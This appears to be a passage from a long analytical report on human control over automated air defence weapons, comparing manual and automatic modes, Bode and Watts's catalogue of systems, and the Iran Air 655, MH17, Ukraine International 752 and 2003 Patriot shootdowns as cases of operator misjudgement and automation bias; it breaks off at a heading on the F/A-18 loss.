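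Manual mode requires the operator's order for a launch, but the operator's other tasks vary a great deal. With the optical version of the British Rapier, the equipment turned a telescope towards the target's bearing, and the operator had to search up and down until the aircraft came into view before firing. Once the aircraft was in view, the operator switched to a narrower view and kept it in the centre with a joystick. After the launch, a computer compared the missile's position with the operator's line of sight and steered the missile onto it. A Buk operator, by one account, sees only a symbol for the target rather than the aircraft itself, and everything after the start of the launch is automatic.

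Finally, the software assesses whether the attack worked, and the operator decides whether to fire again. Here too, the display is usually the operator's only evidence. If a track disappears, the missile may have destroyed the aircraft, or the aircraft may have dropped below the radar's view.

### The same steps in automatic mode

In automatic mode the software goes through these steps without waiting for an order. The crew makes its active decisions beforehand, choosing whether to switch the mode on and within what limits. A naval reference site that Watts and Bode quote gives the distances for the Phalanx gun. Its search radar picks up a threat at 10 miles, and the software starts a track and assigns a priority. At 5 miles a second radar locks on. At about 2 miles, or at another range the software calculates, the gun opens fire and continues until it has destroyed or disabled the threat.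 It then turns to the next threat or stops.

These distances give a rough estimate of how much time the operator has to veto the shot. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about 43 seconds to cover the 8 miles between detection and the first shot, and about 16 seconds to cover the 3 miles between the radar lock and the first shot. At 600 metres per second, these times fall to about 21 and 8 seconds. The operator can follow the engagement on the console, but can only decide whether to stop it.

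The operators of Germany's MANTIS, a gun system that protects bases against rockets and mortar shells, assess what is in the air and decide whether to activate the system. Once activated, it fires without further human input, but the operators monitor it and can shut it down quickly if it picks a wrong target or the situation changes. With Sea Wolf, a missile system that British frigates used to carry, the ship's computers assigned and engaged targets, and an officer in the operations room could cancel a launch.

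An override can also give the operator less control than the word suggests. Watts and Bode say the operator of the French Crotale NG has a time-limited veto, but the description they quote mentions only an option to override the software's choice of sensor. Switching from radar to infrared gives an operator less control than being able to stop an attack.

A weapon's mode also does not always apply to every target. An early version of the Phalanx Block 1B, a 1999 upgrade, could engage missiles automatically but reportedly needed a person to point the gun at small boats. Knowing what an operator did in a particular engagement therefore requires knowing the weapon's version, its mode and the type of target.

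### What the catalogue's figures can show

The catalogue's two proxies for autonomy are response time and the number of targets a system can handle at once. Watts and Bode found response times for six of the eleven close-in weapons, all between 3 and 6 seconds. They found fewer for the eleven area defence systems, and most of those were longer. The table gives the main figures and the type of source for each response time.

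| System | Response time | Targets at once | Source of the response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashtan-M (Russia), close-in | 3–6 seconds | engages 6 | maker |
| MANTIS (Germany), close-in | 4–5 seconds | no data | military news site |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russia), close-in | 4–6 seconds | tracks 20, engages 4 | military reference site |
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands), close-in | 5–6 seconds | tracks 30, prioritises 4 | naval reference site |
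| Crotale NG (France), close-in | 6 seconds | tracks 8 | missile defence advocacy group |
| Rapier FSC (Britain), close-in | 6 seconds | engages 2 | SIPRI |
| S-400 (Russia), area | 9–10 seconds | engages 36 | trade website |
| Buk-M2 (Russia), area | 10–12 seconds | engages 24 | state arms exporter |
| HQ-9 (China), area | about 15 seconds | tracks 100 | Chinese media |

The six ballistic missile defence systems have the longest reach, but they face the fastest targets. The evidence on them is mostly descriptive. Designers of India's system said a human might need to intervene only to abort an interception. MBDA, the European maker of the SAMP/T, advertises it as "highly automated" with an extremely quick response. Israel's Arrow and the American Aegis can both run in automatic mode in certain circumstances. Hawley, who studied the Patriot, considers ballistic missile interception too complex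 and fast for people to take a direct part in.

Most of these numbers come from companies, state exporters and the trade press, and few come with an explanation of how they were measured. Advertised figures are likely to describe performance in good conditions. Justin Bronk, a specialist in air power, told Bode and Watts that makers measure a system's maximum range against large, clumsy aircraft at medium or high altitude, and that the range against a low, agile target is probably much shorter. Makers have the same reason to quote response times from easy tests.

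Some of the numbers are also hard to compare. The state exporter's figure of 24 targets for the Buk-M2 applies to the system at "its full capacity". A Ukrainian officer said in 2016 that a Buk could engage six targets within 90 seconds, or one every 15 seconds, which gives a better idea of how fast a crew works.

Even an accurate response time is only an indirect measure of human control. Bode and Watts ask how much anyone can deliberate about an attack, and abort it if necessary, in about six seconds. This is a fair question about automatic mode, where the weapon may fire as soon as it is ready. In manual mode, however, a short response time helps the operator, because a computer that takes 4 seconds instead of 10 leaves 6 more seconds to think. The same upgrade can therefore strengthen or weaken human control, depending on whether the crew or the software uses the time saved.

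Response time is also a weak proxy for human control in the Rapier and the Phalanx. The Rapier has a response time of 6 seconds, like the Crotale, yet a British artilleryman described it as having a "man in the loop" who switches to manual to engage an enemy aircraft. The catalogue lists no response time for the Phalanx, the standard example of an automatic gun. Bode and Watts, crediting the weapons-law researcher Maya Brehm, also raise concerns about how long a crew leaves automatic mode on and how many targets the system can engage before a person must act again. Both would be better measures of control than response time.

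### From active control to passive supervision

Bode and Watts conclude from the catalogue that operators have gradually moved from active control to passive supervision as each upgrade moved more tasks to software. The Rapier's history fits this well. In the 1970s, its first operators followed the target through a telescope. An upgrade in the early 1980s added a radar that let them choose between the telescope and an automatic "Blind Fire" setting. Its replacement, Sky Sabre, has a command system that its maker advertises as "highly automated" and able to assess and classify hostile targets. The Dutch Goalkeeper gun followed a similar course. In 2012, Thales began work on an upgrade that, according to Dutch press reports, lets the gun detect targets and switch between them faster, partly because of new algorithms.

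Other upgrades gave operators more to do. The Phalanx Block 1B added control stations that let operators see and identify a helicopter or boat before the gun fires. The Goalkeeper upgrade reportedly also let operators track and engage fast boats manually. The Finnish version of the Crotale NG received a thermal camera. A Thales sales manager explained that radar shows that something is there but not what it is, whereas the camera can distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. Designers gave operators a better view of slow or ambiguous targets, because a human eye is useful there and has time to work, but they automated more of the response to fast missiles.

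Much of the shift also happened when new weapons replaced older ones, rather than through upgrades to a single weapon. Naval gunners lost most of their role in aiming when the Phalanx and Sea Wolf replaced older guns. The Phalanx had an automatic mode from the start, and the Royal Navy described the complete Sea Wolf system, which entered service in 1979, as "entirely automatic in operation". The catalogue is weaker evidence that human control declined steadily after that, partly because at least six entries contain no information on upgrades. It supports Bode and Watts's cautious claim of a general trend towards supervision, but it cannot show how much control operators lost at each step.

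### Two hard cases: Phalanx and Iron Dome

The Phalanx and Iron Dome suggest that human supervision is not always inadequate. Many people regard them as models of responsible automation, and there is a good case for that view. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed to their tight limits and human override, and a person has to activate both weapons.

CNAS adds that the software in American autonomous weapons generally compares each object with a library of approved targets and does not attack anything that fails to match. Air defence systems have an automatic mode for large raids that would overwhelm their operators, and systems such as Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control when friendly aircraft are near. CNAS also cites an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted,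 and human operators made most of those mistakes. By this argument, requiring an operator to approve every burst of a Phalanx would add delay and new errors, and the ship could lose its last chance to defend itself.

One objection to relying on limits set in advance is that they do not help an operator judge an object nobody foresaw. A target library excludes objects whose sensor readings do not match a listed target, but a friendly or harmless object can still match one.

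In 1996, during an exercise, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a target for the ship. The gun had locked onto the aircraft instead of the target, though the crew survived. According to the review board, the Phalanx was in manual control, and the ship's gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft had left the gun's range. Because a person had activated the weapon, supervised it and ordered the shot, the accident is evidence against the assumption that manual mode prevents such errors, as well as against the software's ability to tell a friend from a target. A fixed rule or a software lock against firing while the aircraft was within range would have helped.

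Iron Dome's software predicts where a rocket will land and recommends an interception only if people or important facilities are in danger. The American defence department described the system in 2020 as always having a "man in the loop", while some analysts have called it fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets. Both descriptions could fit a crew that approves what the software recommends. But if the software wrongly predicts that a rocket will fall on open ground, the operator receives no recommendation to question.

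In March 2018 Iron Dome launched interceptors at heavy machine-gun fire from the Gaza Strip. General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said the system had detected a launch towards the community of Zikim that behaved like a ballistic missile "in every way". The crew had five seconds to decide. Haimovich blamed an over-sensitive system and denied any human or technical error. He said Israel wanted to maximise its defence and accepted that this had drawbacks.

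Haimovich's defence makes sense as a policy on risk. A crew in doubt should fire, because a missed rocket can kill people and an unnecessary interceptor only costs money. The defence is less reassuring as an account of human control. The operators could have refused to fire, but they had no information in those five seconds showing that they should, so the result was the same as if the system had fired by itself.

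Defenders of these weapons mostly argue that they are safe enough, whereas Bode and Watts ask whether the operator's judgement makes a difference. A weapon can be safe because its surroundings are simple, even if its operator contributes almost nothing. This is probably true of a Phalanx on an empty ocean, where it would be hard to show that more human involvement would help. The same weapon becomes less safe as friendly aircraft, airliners and drones fill the sky, because the crew then needs an understanding it could previously do without.

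### Mass raids, interceptor drones and AI-assisted command

Cheap drones have made the sky more crowded and harder to interpret. They were already a problem when Watts and Bode compiled their catalogue. Watts and Bode cite media reports that drones destroyed up to nine Pantsir systems in Libya in May 2020 alone. Attacks have since grown much larger. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night in April 2024, and Russia has sent hundreds of drones at Ukraine in a single night. Houthi forces in Yemen have also fired drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea.

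A large number of slow targets can leave an operator as short of time as a single fast one. In an invented example, a drone flies at 50 metres per second, the radar detects it at 20 kilometres, and the crew must fire before it is within 3 kilometres. After 6 seconds for processing, the operator has 334 seconds to decide, or more than five minutes. If forty such drones arrive together and one operator considers them in turn, each gets about 8 seconds. If a missile arrives with them and needs 24 seconds of attention, it uses up the time for three drones.

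CNAS justifies automatic mode by the need to cope with raids that overwhelm people, but stresses a quick return to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby. These two aims are likely to conflict in a large raid, because the defender's own fighters and drones are in the air to meet the attack.

Interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase and destroy other drones, divide the work differently. When a pilot flies one by video, a radar crew can direct the pilot to the right area, and the pilot can look at the target before striking it, which is a better basis for judgement than a symbol on a radar display. If terminal guidance software takes over for the last part of the chase, a person has still selected and confirmed the target, provided that the software keeps following the same object. If the software also searches for targets and picks one, the pilot confirms its suggestion or merely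 watches. Commanders have a strong reason to give software this larger role, because it is hard to provide one pilot per interceptor during a raid by hundreds of drones.

Software has also begun to take over work at the command post. Russian media reported in 2018 that the country's aerospace forces had tested an automated control system with "elements of Artificial Intelligence" for the Pantsir and S-400. It would distribute targets among batteries and bypass analysis at command posts. In 2020 unnamed Russian military sources claimed that front-line Pantsirs had received the upgrade, and that it assessed the position and danger of each target and selected the best tactic. These claims are hard to check from outside Russia. If they are accurate, the crew still sees the targets, but the software has already chosen which battery should engage each one and how.

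ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argued in April 2026 that machine-learning software brings a new kind of risk. Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace a mistake afterwards. A machine-learning model learns its rules from examples, and it can give confident but wrong answers when conditions differ from those examples. An unfamiliar drone could cause such an error, and an operator with a few seconds to decide would have little chance of noticing it.

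ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. The exclusion is understandable, since a fixed delay could lead to the loss of a ship, but it would probably cover most of the weapons described here. Five seconds would also not be enough on their own. The Iron Dome crew had that long in 2018 and still fired at machine-gun bullets, because the screen did not show the extra information they needed.

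## What operators knew when airliners were shot down

In 2018, Iron Dome's crew mistakenly fired at machine-gun bullets, wasting some interceptors. Air defence crews who misjudged what was on their screens have also destroyed airliners. The best-known cases are Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. In total, 764 people died in these three shootdowns.

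Bode and Watts use these three cases to examine situational understanding, one of their prerequisites for human control. Their study, published in February 2021, relied partly on press reports, which for Flight 752 came mostly from the first days after the crash. Investigators and courts have since added a good deal of information, and the official record differs from Bode and Watts's account in several places.

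### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes carried the Aegis air defence system, which the US Navy had rarely used in battle.

The crew of the USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an air attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after the Stark's crew had tracked the jet for an hour without firing. The navy then loosened its rules of engagement and told captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend.

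The main official source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the record of an inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. It includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which gives this sequence in UTC:

- **About 06:47.** The airliner takes off, 27 minutes away from any scheduled departure. The crew labels it "unidentified assumed hostile".
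- **Shortly afterwards.** An operator reads an identification signal that Iranian F-14s are known to use, and announces an F-14. One officer suggests that it may be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else disputes the label.
- **The next few minutes.** The aircraft flies towards the ship at 5 or 6 miles a minute and does not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers has less than five minutes to decide from the time he learns of it.
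- **06:53:45.** The aircraft is about 15 miles away, and the height reports reaching Rogers are still correct. Soon afterwards a crew member reports that it is descending, although it is climbing.
- **06:54:05.** Rogers gives the order to fire. The aircraft is about 9 miles away and above 13,000 feet.

Bode and Watts say the decision to fire came at 10:51 local time, only four minutes after the first radar contact at 10:47. But on the same clock, the firing order came at 10:54, so the crew had nearly seven minutes. Rogers himself had less time, and during it he was also commanding two other warships, with one gun out of action and his own ship turning so sharply that it heeled over. The false report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, so the longer interval did little to help anyone catch the error.

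The identification as an F-14 came much earlier, and the crew had more time to question it. The device that reads identification signals accepts replies only from a chosen distance, and the operator had set that distance to the airfield. The setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so someone had to keep adjusting it by hand. Crowe thought the device might have picked up another aircraft, because radio signals were travelling unusually far that day. He accepted that it had registered a military signal at least once. However, the fact-checking site Snopes reports that all the consoles showed only a signal used by both civilian and military aircraft, despite what the crew remembered. In both accounts, the airliner was not sending the military signal.

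Bode and Watts point to a change in the airliner's track number, which the crew used to call up its data, to explain the report that it was descending. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner 4474. Aegis then automatically gave it the number 4131, which the nearby frigate USS Sides was using, and 4474 went to an American A-6 landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who still entered 4474 would have read the altitude of the descending A-6. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from later analyses. Crowe called the misreading the most puzzling mistake of all and wrote that investigators had been unable to reconcile it with the recorded data.

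The officer in charge of air defence could have checked the system's own data, which showed the aircraft climbing. The radio operators could have called on the air traffic control frequencies, which an airline pilot was most likely to answer. According to Snopes, they made four calls on a military emergency frequency and three on a civilian one. Rogers also gave weight to the aircraft's position 3 or 4 miles from the centre of its air corridor, because airliners usually kept to the middle, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. Each of these clues fitted an airliner at least as well as a fighter.

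The captain of the Sides received the same radar data through a link between the ships and did not fire, because he judged that the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. His ship did not have Aegis, as Bode and Watts point out. The comparison is good evidence that Rogers could have reached a different conclusion from the radar data, but weaker evidence that Aegis caused the difference, because the aircraft was heading for the Vincennes, which was in a gunfight. The Sides's specialists also recognised the civilian code only at about the moment the Vincennes fired its missiles.

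Crowe defended Rogers by arguing that none of the crew's errors had been decisive. Without the F-14 label, he said, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it in the same way. If he was right, the crew were much less to blame, but correcting their mistakes would not have saved the passengers. Under the rule for unknown aircraft, the airliner had to show that it was not hostile, and nobody on board knew this.

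Crowe was also judging his own service, and he had given the public a false account soon after the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty's investigators found that it was flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour, climbing and inside the corridor.

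### MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Nobody has publicly established who the missile crew were or what they saw, so a timeline of their decisions isn't possible, but it is clearer what information they lacked.

A complete Buk battery has a vehicle with a large search radar, a command vehicle and one or more launchers. Bode and Watts report that the launcher that hit MH17 was working alone in a field near the town of Snizhne. It could fire using its own radar, but its crew lacked a full battery's wider view of the sky and had no command vehicle to check their judgement. They probably had no link to civilian air traffic control. Steven Zaloga, an expert on Russian weapons, said that such a crew would know little about a target beyond its altitude of 33,000 feet. Some experts suspect that older Buks were also poor at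 recognising civilian aircraft, because Soviet designers built them for a war with NATO.

Most analysts think the missile crew mistook MH17 for a Ukrainian military transport. More than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down in the area in the previous four weeks, so it was understandable to expect another, but at MH17's height that expectation was badly wrong. Ukraine had closed its airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and the Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the crash, counted 160 airliners crossing the area that day. A crew with access to ordinary flight data would have known that a large aircraft flying steadily at 33,000 feet was probably an airliner.

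Bode and Watts treat two separate investigations as one. The Safety Board, whose task was aviation safety, identified the type of weapon. The Joint Investigation Team, made up of detectives and prosecutors from five countries, traced the launcher to Russia and later to the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade of the Russian army. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that a Buk needs three operators with at least a month's training, and suggest that inexperience may have played a part. But a launcher from a regular brigade may well have come with a regular crew. The team ended its active investigation in 2023 without enough evidence to prosecute the people who fired.

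In November 2022, after Bode and Watts's report, the District Court of The Hague convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian, in their absence, of murder for their part in obtaining and deploying the launcher. It acquitted a third Russian. The judges accepted that the crew may have meant to hit a military aircraft, but held that such a mistake did not excuse the killing. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. It held Russia responsible and criticised the lack of measures to identify the target properly.

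In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for civil aviation, found that Russia had breached its duty not to use weapons against civilian aircraft in flight. The decision was about Russia's obligations as a state and did not depend on what the operators could see.

Bode and Watts also report an expert's suggestion that the Buk may have been in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The judges in The Hague and Strasbourg treated the launch as an intentional act by people who were probably wrong about the target, and none of their decisions rests on a finding that the Buk fired by itself.

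### Ukraine International 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences prepared for an American counterstrike. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, placed a Tor-M1 near the flight paths of Tehran's international airport. The Tor-M1 is a vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles, and usually has a crew of three or four.

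Iran's accident investigators set out their version in a *Factual Report* of July 2020 and a final report of March 2021. A Canadian team then checked it against public evidence and classified intelligence in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). In Tehran time, the sequence was:

- **Around midnight.** The Tor-M1 arrives at its position west of the capital.
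- **04:54.** According to Iran, the crew moves the vehicle 100 metres and fails to align its direction system with north again.
- **06:07.** According to Iran, the crew switches from standby to operation.
- **06:12.** Flight 752 takes off.
- **06:13:56.** The operator detects a target. He classes it as a threat and, according to Iran, tries to reach a coordination centre but gets no reply.
- **06:14:41.** He fires a missile. Believing that it has failed, he later fires another.

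The last two clock times come from Iran's 2020 report, as given in the *Factual Report* and by OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight operations staff. They leave 45 seconds between detection and launch. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said three days after the crash that the operator had 10 seconds, and Bode and Watts used a similar figure. Iran revised its timings in the final report, so 45 seconds is approximate. That was very short, but long enough to try the radio again or to watch whether the target was climbing.

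Bode and Watts's account of the case also leaves out the misalignment. The *Factual Report* describes an error of 107 degrees, which the final report changed to 105. The operator saw a target at 250 degrees, roughly west-south-west, flying on a course of 52 degrees, roughly north-east. Subtracting the error gives the true picture:

true direction = 250 − 107 = 143 degrees, or south-east

true course = 52 − 107 + 360 = 305 degrees, or north-west

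An airliner leaving the airport therefore appeared to be coming from the direction of Iraq. (Janes, a publisher of defence information, noticed that a map with the report gave the false course as 56 degrees, but the 4-degree difference does not change this conclusion.) After warnings of cruise missiles from the west, the direction alone could make the target seem hostile.

The misalignment would not have changed the target's height or speed on the display. Missile experts consulted by the Government of Canada said a climbing airliner should have looked different from an incoming cruise missile, but they did not know how clearly this Tor-M1 showed height. The main screen of such systems usually shows just a symbol for an unidentified object. The airliner's identification equipment was working, but Russian military systems may use a different radio band and so fail to read a civilian reply.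 The crew may also have had a camera that could show an airliner's flashing lights, but it was still dark, and light near the horizon could have spoiled the image.

The most useful check was a call to someone with a wider view of the air traffic. Iran says that a joint civil and military centre had the flight's details, but it has not shown whether anyone passed them on to the missile crew. The Government of Canada's team noted that nine other flights had left the airport that night before Flight 752, four of them after the Tor-M1's reported move. If the Tor-M1 was already misaligned and running, those flights would probably have seemed to come from Iraq too, and talking to headquarters about any of them could have exposed the error. Iran says the system was on standby until 06:07, which would explain why nobody noticed the error if standby meant that the radar was off. The team found it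 hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert would have been on standby.

Iran's procedures did not allow the operator to fire when he could not reach his superiors. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), an account of the 2020 report, treats the launch without orders as a further mistake in the chain. Bode and Watts thought Iran had probably loosened its rules of engagement. The Canadian team agreed that commanders had probably delegated authority to lower ranks than usual, but considered it very unlikely that the operator had permission to launch on his own. The team found no evidence of jamming, which Bode and Watts had mentioned as a possible cause of the communications failure. It also noted that an outage should have affected other crews, and that Iran had not reported that any were affected.

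The Canadian team had no access to the Tor-M1's recorders or crew, and it worked for a government that was preparing to claim reparations. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, put the dead at 176, including 55 Canadians. Despite their dispute, Canada and Iran agree that the Tor-M1 was probably misaligned, that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat, and that he fired without approval, so these findings are the most reliable. Bode and Watts did not know whether the Tor-M1 was in manual or automatic mode, although they thought manual was more likely. The Canadian team concluded that the launch was "a deliberate and intended action".

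### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 was approaching Grozny in southern Russia while air defences there were acting against Ukrainian drones. The severely damaged aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakhstan's preliminary report of February 2025 described damage by metal objects from outside the aircraft but did not identify the weapon they came from.

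In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner. He blamed Ukrainian drones and technical faults in the air defence system, but he did not explain the faults or say that the missiles had launched without an order. Neither his statement nor the preliminary report shows which mode the crew used or what was on its screen, so the case provides little evidence about situational understanding. It does show that an airliner was flying where a crew was already firing at small, slow targets.

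### Human error, design and command

Officials in Washington and Tehran blamed the shootdowns on individuals' mistakes. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Fogarty's inquiry blamed the Vincennes's sailors and not Aegis, though the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* added that none of them would face discipline. Iran's president and foreign minister spoke of "human error" when they admitted that their forces had hit Flight 752. Bode and Watts object that this phrase directs attention to imperfect people and away from the technology that shapes what they see and do.

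The objection is a strong one, but people did make mistakes, and some of them could have acted differently. The Tor-M1's operator is the clearest example. If Iran's account is right, he missed a basic step in setting up his equipment and then broke a rule meant for exactly the situation he was in. The Canadian team heard that he may have trained others on the system, which would make inexperience a poor excuse. On the Vincennes, nobody senior checked the report that the aircraft was descending. For MH17, too little is known about the missile crew to say whether they were careless or had been given an impossible task.

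Faulty design explains most in the case of Iran Air 655. A busy crew is likely to make a mistake sooner or later if a track number changes without the captain's knowledge or an identification device stays set to the airfield. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", because the navy had never claimed that it could tell one type of aircraft from another. But he also asked for a display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and for further work to make the displays suit people who have to decide quickly. The navy changed the displays after seven years of research, which it would have had little reason to do if it had blamed only the sailors.

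Bode and Watts go further and attribute the disaster to complexities "inherent" in the way people and machines work together. A better display can remove some of these complexities, so not all are inherent. Others may remain, and Bode and Watts cite analysts who doubted that even the best crew could handle all the data Aegis produced during a battle.

They also regard the three cases as representative of others, including Korean Air Lines 007, which the Soviet Union shot down in 1983. Soviet commanders believed the airliner was an American spy plane and ordered a fighter pilot to attack it. The pilot had followed the plane and seen its lights before he fired the missiles. Misidentification can thus be just as deadly when a person can see the target and little automation is involved.

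Command failures explain more of the other two main cases. Iran's military put the Tor-M1 near a busy airport, told its crews to expect cruise missiles and left the airspace over Tehran open. It rated the risk to departing flights as "low", although controllers had stopped using four air routes near the Iraqi border at about 05:15. The Government of Canada's team could identify only one protection for flights leaving Tehran, the military's approval of each take-off, which helped only if the air defence crews learned of it. Werfelman (2021) reports in *Mistaken Identity* that even Iran's investigators concluded that ineffective risk management had failed to protect the flight. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers from a misaligned radar, a failed radio and an operator who broke the rules.

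The people who sent a launcher to eastern Ukraine without its command vehicle or civilian flight data deprived the crew that shot down MH17 of its best means of recognising an airliner. Ukraine left its higher airspace open, which exposed airliners to that danger but did not cause the launch. If the experts are right that the Buk has trouble recognising civilian aircraft, its design also contributed. A complete battery with a link to air traffic control would still have given the crew a much better chance of identifying the plane.

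Commanders also contributed to the loss of Iran Air 655. They had written the rules directing captains to act early, and they had sent the Vincennes into waters near an airport. Crowe acknowledged that operating so close to the airfield removed much of the warning time that Aegis's long-range radar normally gave, but he blamed geography. He also noted that air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, which suggests that keeping airliners and warships apart would have been hard. Closing the airspace over Tehran for one night was a more realistic option than closing it over a waterway where American warships had been escorting tankers for a year.

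No published inquiry shows that any of these weapons fired without a human decision. Rogers gave an order, the Tor-M1's operator chose to fire, and the courts treated the launch against MH17 as intentional. This supports Bode and Watts's central point that a person can decide to attack without knowing enough to decide well. The cases give less support to the view that automation was the main reason the operators knew too little. The Vincennes's crew had the correct altitude in its own system, and the crews of the Buk and the Tor-M1 needed information that other people had and did not give them.

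Missile experts told the Government of Canada's team that the Tor-M1's operator could probably have stopped each missile in flight by ending its radar guidance. To do so, he would have needed to learn within seconds that his target was an airliner, and there is no sign that anyone told him.

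## Trust in the machine: the Patriot shootdowns and research on supervising automation

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the equipment showed an incoming missile that did not exist. The crews that destroyed airliners over Ukraine and Iran lacked information that other people had, whereas the Patriot crews acted on clear but false information on their screens. Long before the war, psychologists had been studying why trained people accept such information from machines.

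### Why watching a machine is hard

Over-trust means having more confidence in a machine than its performance justifies, and under-trust means having less. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases despite contrary evidence. It can lead to an error of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, or an error of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Bode and Watts treat over-trust and automation bias as the same thing, but an operator with ten seconds to decide may follow a machine without trusting it, because they have no other information.

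Under-trust can also be dangerous. Hawley warns in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators who hold the system back during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed. The USS Vincennes crew wrongly reported that Iran Air 655 was descending. Bode and Watts give this as an example of under-trust, but it looks more like a misreading under stress, since there is no sign that anyone considered the system's correct altitude figure and rejected it.

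The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave the parts they cannot automate to people. The operator must watch for rare faults, which people do badly after about half an hour, and must take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, but the operator gets little practice because the machine normally does the job. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need a human, may require the most spending on training.

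Air defence has all of these problems. After the 2003 losses, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In the quiet hours, the operator has little to do, yet must monitor more indicators than on an older system because the machine has more parts. In the minute of panic, the operator must first work out what the machine has been doing. Bode and Watts describe this as a swing between too little work and too much.

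Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Kahn and colleagues use the example of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Automation had made stalls so rare that pilots had little experience of them, and a flurry of alerts made this stall hard to recognise.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. (Bode and Watts give the date as 24 March.) It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars,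 was coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification signal, received no reply and had about one minute to decide. Its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence, and it did, killing both of the Tornado's airmen instantly.

The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered the identification signal. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a friendly jet descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. Bode and Watts point out that with narrower criteria, the computer may miss a real missile that flies slightly slower than expected or comes from another angle.

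The Tornado did not reply because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although having them would have made no difference if the Tornado's identification equipment had lost all power.

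The battery also had little outside information. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft as friendly.

Over-trust appears in the board's account of training. The army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

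It is unclear which mode the battery was using. Hawley blames the army's reliance on automatic mode for both losses. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode but writes that the crew "launched the missile", and the board's point about waiting makes sense only if the crew could choose when to fire. A person therefore probably approved the shot at the Tornado. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew would have had the same minute to veto the shot.

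### The F/A-18

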